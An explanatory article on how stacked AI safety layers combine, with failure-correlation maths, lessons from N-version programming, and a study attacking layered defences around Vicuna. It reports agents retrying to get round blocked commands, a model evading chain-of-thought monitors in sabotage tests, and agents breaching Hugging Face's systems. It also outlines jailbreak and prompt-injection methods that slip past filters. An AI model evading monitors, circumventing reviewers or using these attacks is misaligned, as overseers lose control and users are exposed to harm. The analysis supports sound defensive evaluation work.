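# Do stacked AI safety interventions add up, overlap or interfere with each other?

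## What are the layers of an AI safety stack, and where does each one act?

A large language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, train their models on huge amounts of text. The models pick up some knowledge that people could use to do serious damage, for example about pathogens or breaking into computer networks. So developers protect each model with several safety measures, called *layers*. A model's layers, in the order in which they act, make up its *stack*.

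Two safety layers may catch different attacks or the same ones, and one may even weaken the other, so adding a layer does not guarantee a matching gain in safety. How the layers combine depends largely on where in the system each one acts and what information it receives.

The two kinds of attack that matter most here are jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a *jailbreak*, a user writes a prompt that gets a model to give help it should refuse. In a *prompt injection*, someone other than the user hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and these divert the model from the user's task. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, describes a jailbreak as rewriting a harmful prompt P, which the model would refuse, into a new prompt T(P). The attack succeeds if the response fulfils the intent of P. Whoever scores the attack compares the response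 with P, because T(P) may look nothing like P, but a filter on incoming prompts receives only T(P).

Suppose two users send requests to an assistant that can browse the web. One wants to purify a restricted chemical and presents the question as a scene for a novel. The other asks which cleaning products are dangerous to store together. A crude system would treat the requests alike because both mention chemicals and harm.

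### Before the model starts writing

The company that runs the assistant puts a *system prompt*, a block of standing instructions, before the user's message. This is the easiest place to add a safety layer, since it takes only a few sentences telling the model, for example, to refuse to help with dangerous chemistry or to ask before it spends money. A safety system prompt changes only the text the model reads, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it.

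The effect of such instructions varies a great deal between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report released with the model, reports tests that placed models in realistic workplace applications with ambiguous instructions and counted how often a task ended in something like an unauthorised purchase or a data leak. A written policy on when to ask the user for confirmation reduced the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

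The next layer is the *input filter*, a classifier that reads the prompt and passes or blocks it. It is often a *guard model*, a separate language model used only to classify prompts or responses as allowed or not allowed. The filter doesn't change the model it protects. Wrongly blocking the cupboard question would add to the system's *false refusal rate*, the share of harmless requests that get no answer, whichever layer is responsible. The novel is harder to classify because there is no answer to check yet, and the prompt alone may not be enough to tell whether the scene calls for a working procedure or a paragraph of atmospheric description.

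In *Constitutional Classifiers*, an Anthropic paper, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) also trained their input filter to block prompts that set up a code between user and model, or that otherwise disguise the answer so that nobody could understand it without the prompt. They did this because their output filter reads the answer without the prompt, so it would miss a coded answer.

Some systems alter the prompt instead of screening it. In *voting over perturbed copies*, the system makes several copies of the prompt, changes a few random characters in each, runs the model on all of them and refuses if most copies produce a refusal. The method suits attacks that append a near-gibberish string, found by automated search, to the request, because changing a few characters tends to break the string. An attack written in fluent English as a scene from a novel usually still works, since the changes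 leave its meaning mostly intact. Each extra copy also takes more compute.

### Inside the model

If nothing has stopped the request, *refusal training* can still lead the model to decline it. Developers show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, then reward it for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. This adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The same computation that interprets the novel also determines whether the model continues it, so a prompt that changes how the model reads the scene can change whether it refuses. The model can use the whole conversation but nothing outside it, such as what the same user asked yesterday in another window, unless the developer supplies it.

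Refusal training can improve a lot from one model to the next. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can overstate the improvement. OpenAI notes in the system card that attacker models wrote its fixed set of jailbreak prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models.

Developers also train models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, which ranks instructions by their source. The system prompt outranks the user, and the user outranks text that the model retrieves from web pages, files or tools. Suppose the assistant looks up the cupboard question on a manufacturer's page, where somebody has planted a line telling AI assistants to forward the user's emails. A model that has learned the hierarchy treats the line as part of the page's contents and continues answering the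 question about bleach.

Models have to learn the hierarchy because, unlike ordinary software, they don't keep their inputs in separate channels. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, point out that an agent, meaning a model that uses tools, puts everything into a single context with only textual markers in between. The model processes that context as one sequence, so untrusted text can imitate trusted text. Training therefore makes a model tend to follow the hierarchy but doesn't guarantee that it will.

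OpenAI reports that in its own automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of hidden-instruction attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, ran 1,810 selected attacks and estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario would succeed, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The results differ partly because OpenAI's figure is an average over single queries, and probably also because of the choice of attacks.

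*Representation-level defences* act on the model's *activations*, the long lists of numbers that the network computes between receiving the prompt and producing the next token. One such method, *circuit breakers*, trains the model with a penalty for similarity to the original model's activations on harmful text and for any difference from them on harmless text. A model that starts on a harmful answer then tends to veer off, sometimes into nonsense, and the hope is that this happens however the prompt was worded.

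At each step, *latent adversarial training* searches for the disturbance to the model's activations, within a fixed size limit, that would do most to bring about a harmful answer. It then adjusts the weights to minimise the model's error under that disturbance, so that the model learns to refuse despite it. Since every prompt acts through the activations, this might cover attacks that nobody has written yet. But both methods depend on the examples of harm that developers choose, and the model may respond worse to a harmless question whose activations resemble those of a harmful one.

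A *probe* reads the same activations without changing them. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, and it adds very little computation because the model has already computed its inputs. A probe may detect a dangerous topic that the wording hides from an outside filter, as long as the model's activations represent that topic. If developers later retrain the model, the activations may shift and the probe may no longer fit them.

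### During and after the answer

Two further methods act while the model writes. *Steering* adds a fixed vector v to the activations h, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common way to find v is to subtract the model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. In its simplest form, steering applies to every request, so it pushes both the cupboard question and the novel towards refusal. *Altered decoding* raises the probability of candidate tokens that would begin or continue a safe answer, without editing the activations. Because it works token by token, it can miss a dangerous procedure made up entirely of innocuous words.

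The *output filter* is the first layer that can check the answer itself. The novelist's framing does little to help the user if the reply contains a readable purification procedure. Because users expect to see the words as they are generated, the filter has to judge unfinished text. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict at each point, using the text so far, whether the complete answer would be harmful. The system stops the answer when the filter's score crosses a threshold. In one version, the score is the highest that any token has received so far, so it never falls. This suits streaming because the system can't take back text that the user has already read.

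A filter's placement can matter as much as its accuracy. Sharma and colleagues paid outsiders to attack an early version of their system, and one report looked at first like a complete jailbreak. The classifier had flagged the text, but a programming error then let users receive up to 128 more tokens.

When a model can run commands as well as talk, developers add layers that check its actions. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a layer called auto-review uses a second model to check certain commands that would run outside the agent's *sandbox*, a sealed-off computing environment, and block those it classifies as unsafe. OpenAI also runs monitors that read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before answering or acting, and halt activity that looks unauthorised. These monitors depend on the chain of thought being informative. OpenAI found that Astra had more control over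 its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

The last layer is *offline detection*, in which a developer searches past activity for signs of abuse. It can connect requests that a user has spread over many conversations, each harmless on its own. It happens too late to withhold those answers, but the developer can still close the account.

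### Layers that block and layers that alter

Input filters, output filters, probes and command reviewers only allow or block. Everything else on the route alters what the model generates. (Some output filters rewrite a bad answer instead of withholding it, and those alter too.)

| Layer | What it works from | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety system prompt | The conversation, as the model reads it | Alters |
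| Input filter | The prompt | Blocks |
| Voting over perturbed copies | Changed prompts and the responses to them | Alters |
| Refusal training, instruction hierarchy | The conversation, as the model reads it | Alters |
| Circuit breakers, latent adversarial training | Activations | Alters |
| Probe | Activations | Blocks |
| Steering | Activations | Alters |
| Altered decoding | Probabilities of the next token | Alters |
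| Output filter | The answer so far | Blocks |
| Command review, live monitors | Proposed actions, chain of thought | Blocks |

If a new layer can only block, and nothing else in the stack changes, adding it never makes the stack less secure against a fixed list of attacks. An attack succeeds afterwards only if it succeeded before and the new layer lets it through, so the number of successful attacks can't grow. The layer can, however, raise the false refusal rate.

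An altering layer has no such guarantee, because it changes the model's answers. The model might now answer a request it used to refuse. The layer might also change the style of harmful answers, so that an output filter trained on the old style misses them.

The guarantee for blocking layers also holds only if the model stops once it is blocked, and agents often keep going. After auto-review rejects a command, the model is told of the rejection and continues working. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort tried to get round the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something very similar, and exploited gaps in a badly configured reviewer in 0.3% of runs. Astra made no such attempts. The effectiveness of this blocking layer depends partly on how the model it reviews was trained.

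### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

The case for stacking layers comes from older industries. Nuclear engineers and computer security specialists call the practice *defence in depth*. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) borrows the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's wording, that "no single layer, no matter how robust, is exclusively relied upon". The usual picture is the Swiss cheese model of James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents in complex systems. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up and let a hazard through.

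Sharma and colleagues cite Reason for their own design, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* states the principle directly: "We stack interventions to create safety through redundancy." Stacking provides redundancy only if the layers have holes in different places. Extra layers add little if whatever gets a request past one also tends to get it past the next. In most of the accidents Reason described, nobody was looking for the holes, whereas a jailbreaker searches for a path through all of them and can try again after each failure.

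In July 2026, OpenAI's agents compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a hacking test called ExploitGym. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the incident showed that isolated computing environments, one layer of the stack, could not contain highly capable models by themselves.

### What developers say they deploy

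By late 2026 OpenAI said it used most of the layers above. Its listed protections against cyber abuse include trained refusals, system-level classifiers and offline detection. It had added activation classifiers, which are probes, with GPT-5.6. With Astra, it made the model refuse more readily for accounts it considers high-risk, and added monitors that can stop the model's own unauthorised actions. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* grouped these layers under model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The company accepts some false refusals, and warned before Astra's release that the checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

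Anthropic sells one model with two different safety stacks, which is close to a natural experiment. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes the two as configurations of a single model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* reports that in the previous generation, released in June, prompts to Fable went through classifiers that flagged cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, the building of advanced AI, and distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs). Anthropic said at the time that it had tuned these safeguards to be cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them.

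Industry lists also include layers that act outside the handling of a single request. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, counts limits on a model's capabilities and controls on who can access it.

Testing a model with some safeguards switched off can show whether an individual layer works, which a test of the complete product may not. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before the model's release on November 17, 2026. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the model with different safeguards switched on. In one test, SecureBio asked for help with evading biological screening. With the system-level biology classifiers off, an early version rarely refused, although earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused in that condition. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied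 an updated version that refused every request.

OpenAI had itself noticed jailbreak resistance weakening and adjusted the refusal boundaries of GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol in response. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits the company for disclosing this plainly. In SecureBio's test, every version with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so the testers would have found nothing wrong if they had tried only those versions.

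## When should adding a second layer help, and by how much?

SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with every safeguard running did not indicate how much each layer contributed. To judge a combination, a tester needs to compare its performance with how well the layers should do together, given how well each does alone.

The usual way to estimate how much a second layer helps is to multiply the layers' failure rates. If two layers each miss a tenth of attacks, the pair should miss a hundredth. This assumes that the layers fail independently, meaning that one layer's failure on an attack makes the other's neither more nor less likely. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers safety techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If disaster requires ten of them to fail at once, and their failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. *Data Governance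 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same rule, remarks that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", and adds that the product needs correcting wherever independence fails.

### Two filters facing the same attack

Suppose a system has an input filter and an output filter, and either can block. Let p1 be the share of attacks that get past the input filter and p2 the share that get past the output filter. Suppose also, for now, that the model itself never refuses, so an attack succeeds exactly when it gets past both filters. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the probability of that as

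joint failure = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

where ρ is the correlation between the two filters' failures. It is zero if they fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

The formula is an identity, so it holds for any two filters. Each filter scores 1 when an attack gets past it and 0 when it doesn't. The average product of the two scores is the joint failure rate, so their covariance is the joint failure rate minus p1·p2. A score with average p has standard deviation √(p(1−p)). Correlation is covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and rearranging that equation gives the formula.

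If p1 = 0.2 and p2 = 0.1, the square root is 0.12. Independent filters would let through 0.02 of attacks, but with ρ = 0.5 the figure is 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. Out of 1,000 attacks, the output filter alone misses 100. A developer who assumes independence would expect the input filter to catch 80 of those, but it catches 20, a quarter of the expected reduction.

The benefit of adding a second filter should be measured against the better filter alone, since the developer could have deployed just that one. The benefit looks larger when measured against the weaker input filter. That filter alone misses 200 attacks, and adding the output filter cuts the number to 80, which is two-thirds of the reduction expected if the filters failed independently.

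A correlation of 0.5 is close to the maximum for these two filters, which is about 0.67. Any attack that gets past both filters has got past the output filter, so joint failure can't exceed 0.1, and setting 0.02 + 0.12ρ equal to 0.1 gives ρ ≈ 0.67. Joint failure also can't be negative, so ρ can't fall below about −0.17. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the general maximum as √(a(1−b) / (b(1−a))), where a is the smaller failure rate and b the larger. This reaches 1 only when the rates are equal, so it is risky to compare raw correlations between pairs of layers with very different failure rates.

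Yang also calculates how many independent layers, each failing at the geometric mean g of the actual rates, would all fail together as often as the real stack. This number is ln(joint failure) / ln(g). In the example, g is about 0.14 and the two filters are worth 1.29 layers, compared with 1.18 if they overlapped totally. Real pairs can score about as low. Yang found that two AI judges of agents' actions each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions and both missed the same 5.2%, where independence predicts 1.1%, so the pair is worth about 1.31 layers.

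The identity requires both failure rates and the correlation to be measured on the same inputs. A tester who searches separately for prompts that beat the input filter and prompts that beat the output filter may find that the same harmful requests can get past each, but this doesn't show that any single prompt beats both. The identity also assumes that neither layer changes what the other receives. In a real stack, one layer may rewrite the prompt or alter the answer before the next layer sees it, so the failure rate that a tester measured for the next layer alone may no longer apply.

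A second layer can be worth adding even if its failures are highly correlated with the first layer's. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that it cuts joint failure by p1 × (1 − c), where p1 is the first layer's miss rate and c is the share of those misses that the second layer also misses. A blocking layer therefore helps whenever it catches any attack that the existing layers miss. How much it helps depends on its performance on those attacks, which may be much worse than its average performance.

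### Counting the undefended model only once

So far we have assumed that the model never refuses. In most experiments it sometimes does, and the reported attack success rates reflect those refusals.

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran an automated search for fluent jailbreaks against Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a small open model from 2023 with weak refusal training. With no added layers, 74% of 300 attempts succeeded, and several of the layers they tested left that rate almost unchanged. Suppose a developer stacks two such layers, each with a measured attack success rate of 0.74. Multiplying the rates gives 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.55, which implies that the stack stops a quarter of the successful attacks, even though neither layer stops any. The same calculation for seven such layers gives a success rate of 12%.

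The error comes from counting the model's own resistance once for each layer. To correct it, let p0 be the attack success rate on the undefended model. Attacks that fail against that model will also fail when filters stand around it, so only the share p0 matters. Of those attacks, the first layer lets through the fraction p1/p0 and the second lets through p2/p0. If the layers decide independently within this group, the fraction that gets past both is (p1/p0) × (p2/p0). Multiplying by p0 turns this back into a share of all attacks:

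corrected independence prediction = p1·p2 / p0

For n layers, the prediction is the product of all n success rates divided by p0 raised to the power n − 1. Two useless layers now correctly give 0.74 × 0.74 / 0.74 = 0.74. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results include a real pair of this kind, a filter for improbable text (0.72 alone) and a filter for odd tokens (0.74 alone). Plain multiplication predicts 0.53 for the pair. The corrected formula predicts 0.72, which matches the success rate they measured when they attacked the pair. This was an easy test because both filters blocked almost nothing that the search produced.

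The derivation assumes that each layer only blocks and does not change the model's answers. All three rates must come from the same attacks, scored by the same rule. The same attacks must also beat the undefended model on every run, which is only roughly true if the model chooses its words partly at random. Among those attacks, whether one layer blocks an attack must be unrelated to whether the other does. If a layer alters the model instead of blocking, p1/p0 is no longer the fraction it lets through. The formula can still serve as a yardstick, but it does not necessarily describe two independent mechanisms.

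The correction can change the verdict on a stack. In the earlier pair, p1 = 0.2, p2 = 0.1 and the joint rate is 0.08. If every attack beats the undefended model, the predicted joint rate is 0.02, so the actual rate is four times the prediction. If only a quarter of attacks do, the prediction is 0.02 / 0.25 = 0.08, and the filters perform as well as independent ones. The whole correlation of 0.5 would then come from the model refusing the same three-quarters of the attacks in both measurements.

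For the same reason, a high correlation between two layers isn't always evidence of a shared blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a correlation of 1.000 between two layers on 800 prompts, but neither layer had blocked any of them, so both sets of results were those of the undefended model.

### Why separately built layers fail together

Dividing by p0 accounts for attacks that the model resists by itself, but some of the remaining attacks may be hard for almost any filter to recognise. Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes the majority answer. They hoped that the teams would make different mistakes.

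That hope is too optimistic even if the teams never exchange a word, as Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that teams might write that would fail on x. This measures how hard the input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

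joint failure = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the independence prediction. The variance can't be negative, and it is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. So whenever difficulty varies, separately written programs fail together more often than multiplication predicts.

Suppose two programs each fail 40% of the time on the same half of the inputs and never on the other half. Each has a mean failure rate of 20%, so multiplying the rates predicts that both will fail on 4% of inputs. But both fail on 16% of the hard half, which is 8% of all inputs. When the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails is 40% instead of 20%. The corrected prediction with p0 = 0.5 is also 8%, because half the inputs are easy when the undefended model already resists half the attacks.

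The spread of difficulty matters even more as layers accumulate. In each row below, a single layer fails 20% of the time on average.

| How hard the inputs are | One layer fails | Two fail together | Three fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs: 20% failure | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| Half: 40% failure; half: none | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.032 |
| One in five: certain failure; the rest: none | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

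In the last case a developer could add layers for ever without stopping another attack.

When failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs, multiplying the layers' failure rates can greatly underestimate how often both fail. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which all the failures fall within 1% of inputs. A single program fails on 0.58% of all inputs, and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%. Multiplying the single-program rates gives 0.0034%, which is too low by a factor of about 110.

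#### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption with real programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, for a simple anti-missile system that reads radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. In 1984, Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million more random tests.

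Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the tests, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were about geometry. The programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This fault caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed every time the second did. The specification didn't cause these mistakes. The common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all turned up at both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up the same habits from the same teachers.

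Programs written by AI also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes how Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents from five vendors and three programming languages. In each language, two or more programs failed together on over 420 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, the expected counts would have been 6 for Pascal, 6 for Rust and 57 for Python.

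Knight and Leveson's result rules out independence for one small program, and they said it might not extend to others. Extra versions could still improve reliability. Littlewood and colleagues report that Knight and Leveson also calculated how every possible trio of versions would have done under majority voting, and that the average trio was about ten times as reliable as the average single program. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so the average doesn't guarantee an improvement in any particular system.

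#### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model suits two components built by the same process, such as two guard models that one team trains in the same way. Layers that work on different principles may tend to fail on different inputs. In a later model that Littlewood and colleagues describe, each method has its own difficulty function, and the probability that both layers fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities, p1·p2, plus the covariance of the two functions. This covariance can be negative, so two layers can in theory fail together less often than independent layers would.

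In a hypothetical example, half of all attacks contain a gibberish string and half are in fluent English. Filter A misses 10% of the gibberish attacks and 90% of the fluent ones, or 50% overall. Filter B misses 70% of the gibberish attacks and 10% of the fluent ones, or 40% overall. Multiplying the overall rates gives an estimate that 20% of attacks get past both filters. But if the filters fail independently within each type, 7% of gibberish attacks and 9% of fluent ones get past both, which is 8% overall.

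Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative correlation between two versions of a real program. In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) were more hopeful about intrusion detection systems, because a designer can look at the clues each detector uses and guess which attacks it will miss. They recommend measuring detectors separately for each type of attack. An average score doesn't show which attacks a detector misses, so the two detectors with the best averages may not make the best pair.

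A second layer needs to be effective as well as different from the first. Suppose a good training method produces filters that each miss 10% of attacks, and two of them together miss 3%. Pairing one of them with a completely different filter that misses half of all attacks would give a combined miss rate of 5%, even if the two failed independently, so the developer would do better with a second filter made by the good method.

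Improving the layers can also make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* models a trade-off in which debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may reduce the diversity between versions. Similarly, if a developer retrains two filters on the same past jailbreaks, both would improve, but the attacks they still miss might increasingly be the same ones.

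### The cost in false refusals

Under a *veto rule*, any layer can block a request. An attack then has to get past every layer, but each added layer can also wrongly refuse harmless requests that the others would allow. If each of n independent layers wrongly refuses a share f of harmless requests, the stack refuses 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ of them. Seven layers that each wrongly refuse 1% would together refuse 6.8%.

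A developer who wants to keep the total false refusal rate at 1% has to hold each of the seven layers to about 0.14%. For a classifier, that usually means raising the score at which it blocks, which makes it miss more attacks. Adding a weak layer can therefore reduce security. Suppose a good filter misses 10% of attacks when it can refuse 1% of harmless requests, but 25% when it can refuse only 0.5%. The developer adds a weak filter that misses 80% of attacks at a 0.5% false refusal rate, and raises the good filter's blocking threshold so that it also refuses only 0.5%, which keeps the total at about 1%. Even if the filters fail independently, the pair now misses 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% of attacks, twice as many as the good filter did alone.

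Two layers refuse fewer harmless requests in total when their false refusals overlap. If each layer refuses 1% of harmless requests, together they refuse 1.99% if their refusals are independent, but only 1% if they refuse the same requests. In general, layers that refuse shares f1 and f2 of harmless requests together refuse f1 + f2 minus the share that both refuse. Layers that work very differently may therefore stop more attacks but also refuse more harmless requests.

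Alotaibi and Ahmed measured false refusals with seven layers and 100 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Each layer's false refusal rate, including refusals by the model itself, was between 8% and 39%. When the researchers tested the layers separately, 60 of the prompts were refused by at least one layer. They calculated that independent layers would have refused 81, so the refusals overlapped. But when all seven layers ran together, they refused 83.

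The figure of 81 contains the same double counting as the product of attack success rates. Vicuna refused 8% of the prompts with no added layers, and the calculation includes that 8% seven times. Counting it once lowers the independence figure to about 68, which makes the stack look even worse. The stack refused 23 prompts that no layer had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed trace this to the two layers that alter generation, a system prompt that encourages refusal and a vote over perturbed copies of the prompt. Together these layers produced refusals that neither produced alone, which no formula built from separate measurements would have predicted.

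### Adding up, overlapping and interfering

To classify a two-layer stack, let S be its measured attack success rate, I the corrected independence prediction p1·p2/p0, and B the attack success rate with only the better layer in place. All three must come from the same attacks.

- The layers *add up* if S is about equal to I, or lower.
- They *overlap* if S is above I but below B. The second layer helps, though less than independence would predict.
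- They *interfere* if S is above B, because the system would then be safer with one of the layers removed.

If S equals B, the two layers overlap completely, and the weaker one adds no protection against these attacks. A longer stack can beat its best single layer and still contain a layer that makes it worse, so the test for interference is to compare the whole stack with the same stack minus one layer.

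Layers can also interfere on measures other than attacks, such as false refusals or the quality of ordinary answers, so a claim of interference has to specify the measure. Under a veto rule, almost any added filter slightly increases false refusals. The size of that increase therefore matters, as does whether it exceeds what the layers' separate rates would predict.

Suppose a tester measures 0.2 and 0.1 for two layers separately and 0.08 for both together. The layers overlap if p0, the value for the undefended model, is 1, but they add up if p0 is 0.25, so the tester needs to measure the undefended model too. A *factorial test* provides all four numbers by trying every combination of layers, including none.

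The first definition includes the word "about" because measured rates vary by chance. If I is 0.02, a tester who runs 100 attacks expects two successes, and seeing four or none would be little evidence that the true rate differs from I. Lower rates take far more trials to confirm. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 requires about 4,600 trials in a row without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that at the reliability life-critical software needs, experiments can't establish independence and the arguments for it are too weak to justify assuming it. No such test could come close to confirming the figure of 0.0000000001 for ten safety techniques.

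### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Every failure rate above is an average over some mix of attacks. Knight and Leveson generated their test cases at random, but Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control the mix.

The two layers above, which each fail 40% of the time on the same half of inputs and never on the rest, fail together on 8% of inputs. An attacker who identifies that half and sends only those inputs succeeds 16% of the time, even though the layers are unchanged and still fail independently given the input. If one input in five is certain to get through both layers and the rest never do, finding that fifth raises the attacker's success rate from 20% to 100%. The attacker gains nothing by choosing inputs only if all inputs are equally hard for the layers to stop.

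Against such an attacker, a pair of layers should be judged by its worst case, the type of attack for which the product of the two miss rates is highest. The gibberish and fluent-English filters do well by this standard. Each has a serious weakness, but even an attacker who knows both filters' miss rates can't get more than 9% of attacks of either type past both. A pair with a lower average joint failure rate could be much worse to rely on if one type of attack beat both layers nearly every time.

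Attackers can also try again. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, 50 attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success. At 8% per attempt, that chance is over 98%. Real attempts are rarely independent, since attackers can learn from a failed attempt and adjust the next one.

Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, measure security by the attacker's effort, counted in attempts, much as engineers measure reliability by time to failure. They studied a motor controller with three encrypted communication channels. An attacker who wants to send false commands has to break two of the three, and giving each channel its own key can make that substantially harder. But an attacker who only wants to read the data needs to break just one, so each extra channel gives them another target.

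## Do the layers of a real stack fail on the same attacks?

Since some attacks are harder to stop than others, layers should fail together more often than we would expect from multiplying their separate failure rates. Researchers have only begun to measure how much more often in a working safety stack. The most detailed attempt is Alotaibi and Ahmed's study, which first appeared in August 2026 and changed substantially in a November revision. They put seven layers around a language model and attacked each layer by itself, then four of the pairs, then the whole stack. They also ran the same attacks with no added layers, and that control changes how most of their other results should be read.

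### Seven layers, two models and two attackers

Two of the seven layers are filters that look only at the surface of the prompt. One blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable, and the other blocks unusual tokens. Two more layers are probes, which read activations from the middle of the network and from nearer its input. A guard model checks both the prompt and the answer. The last two layers alter what the model generates. The *priming prompt* is a system prompt that encourages refusal, and the *voting layer* takes a vote over four copies of the prompt with 10% of the characters changed. Alotaibi and Ahmed set the thresholds of the surface filters and probes so that each would block about 1% of ordinary instructions from an outside collection.

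They tested two open models from 2023 with 7 billion parameters each: Vicuna-7B-v1.5, which refuses little, and Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses far more readily. The tests used a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, along with 100 harmless requests that resemble them. Each attack ran three times from different random starts, so the attack success rates below are out of 300 attempts unless stated otherwise. An automated grader decided whether each answer was harmful enough to count as a success.

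Both attacks were adaptive. The first is a genetic search that recombines and mutates fluent sentences that frame the request, and it tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per behaviour. The second uses an attacker language model that rewrites its prompt based on the target's reply, and it tried only 24. The table gives the results for Vicuna.

| Layer in place | Attack success, genetic search | Attack success, attacker model | Harmless requests refused |
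|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Improbable-text filter | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Odd-token filter | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Middle probe | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Early probe | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Priming prompt | 75% | 7% | 39% |
| Voting layer | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 3% | 19% | 26% |

Against the genetic search, five of the seven layers made no measurable difference. (Two of the rates are slightly above 74% because each search against a layer continued from the prompts produced by the undefended run.) Some of these layers work well against weaker attacks. The improbable-text filter blocked all 100 prompts that carried a ready-made gibberish string, but none of 100 fluent ones. The middle probe blocked 89 of the 100 harmful requests in their plain form, but none after the search had rewritten them.

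### Are the same behaviours reachable past each layer?

Alotaibi and Ahmed first compared layers by behaviour, asking whether an attacker who can get a particular harmful answer past one layer can usually get it past another. They ran a separate search against each layer, so the prompts differed, but every search covered the same 100 behaviours. For the fifteen pairs that leave out the guard model, the correlation between the two layers' failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

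Those figures alone don't establish that the layers share weaknesses, because runs with no added layers also correlate. The August version of the study, which relied on a single run of each search, reported correlations from 0.30 to 0.75 and concluded that layers with no mechanism in common still fail together. For the November version, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the genetic search three times against Vicuna with no added layers and correlated the runs with each other. The average correlation was 0.62. There were no layers to share a weakness, so the correlation could only have come from the model, the behaviours, the search and the grader.

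The correlations for the fifteen pairs look ordinary against that baseline. Five are above 0.62 and ten are below. The largest excess is 0.026, which is small given that the three control correlations range from 0.56 to 0.66. Even the correlation between the two probes, which read the same network and were trained on the same examples, is only 0.65.

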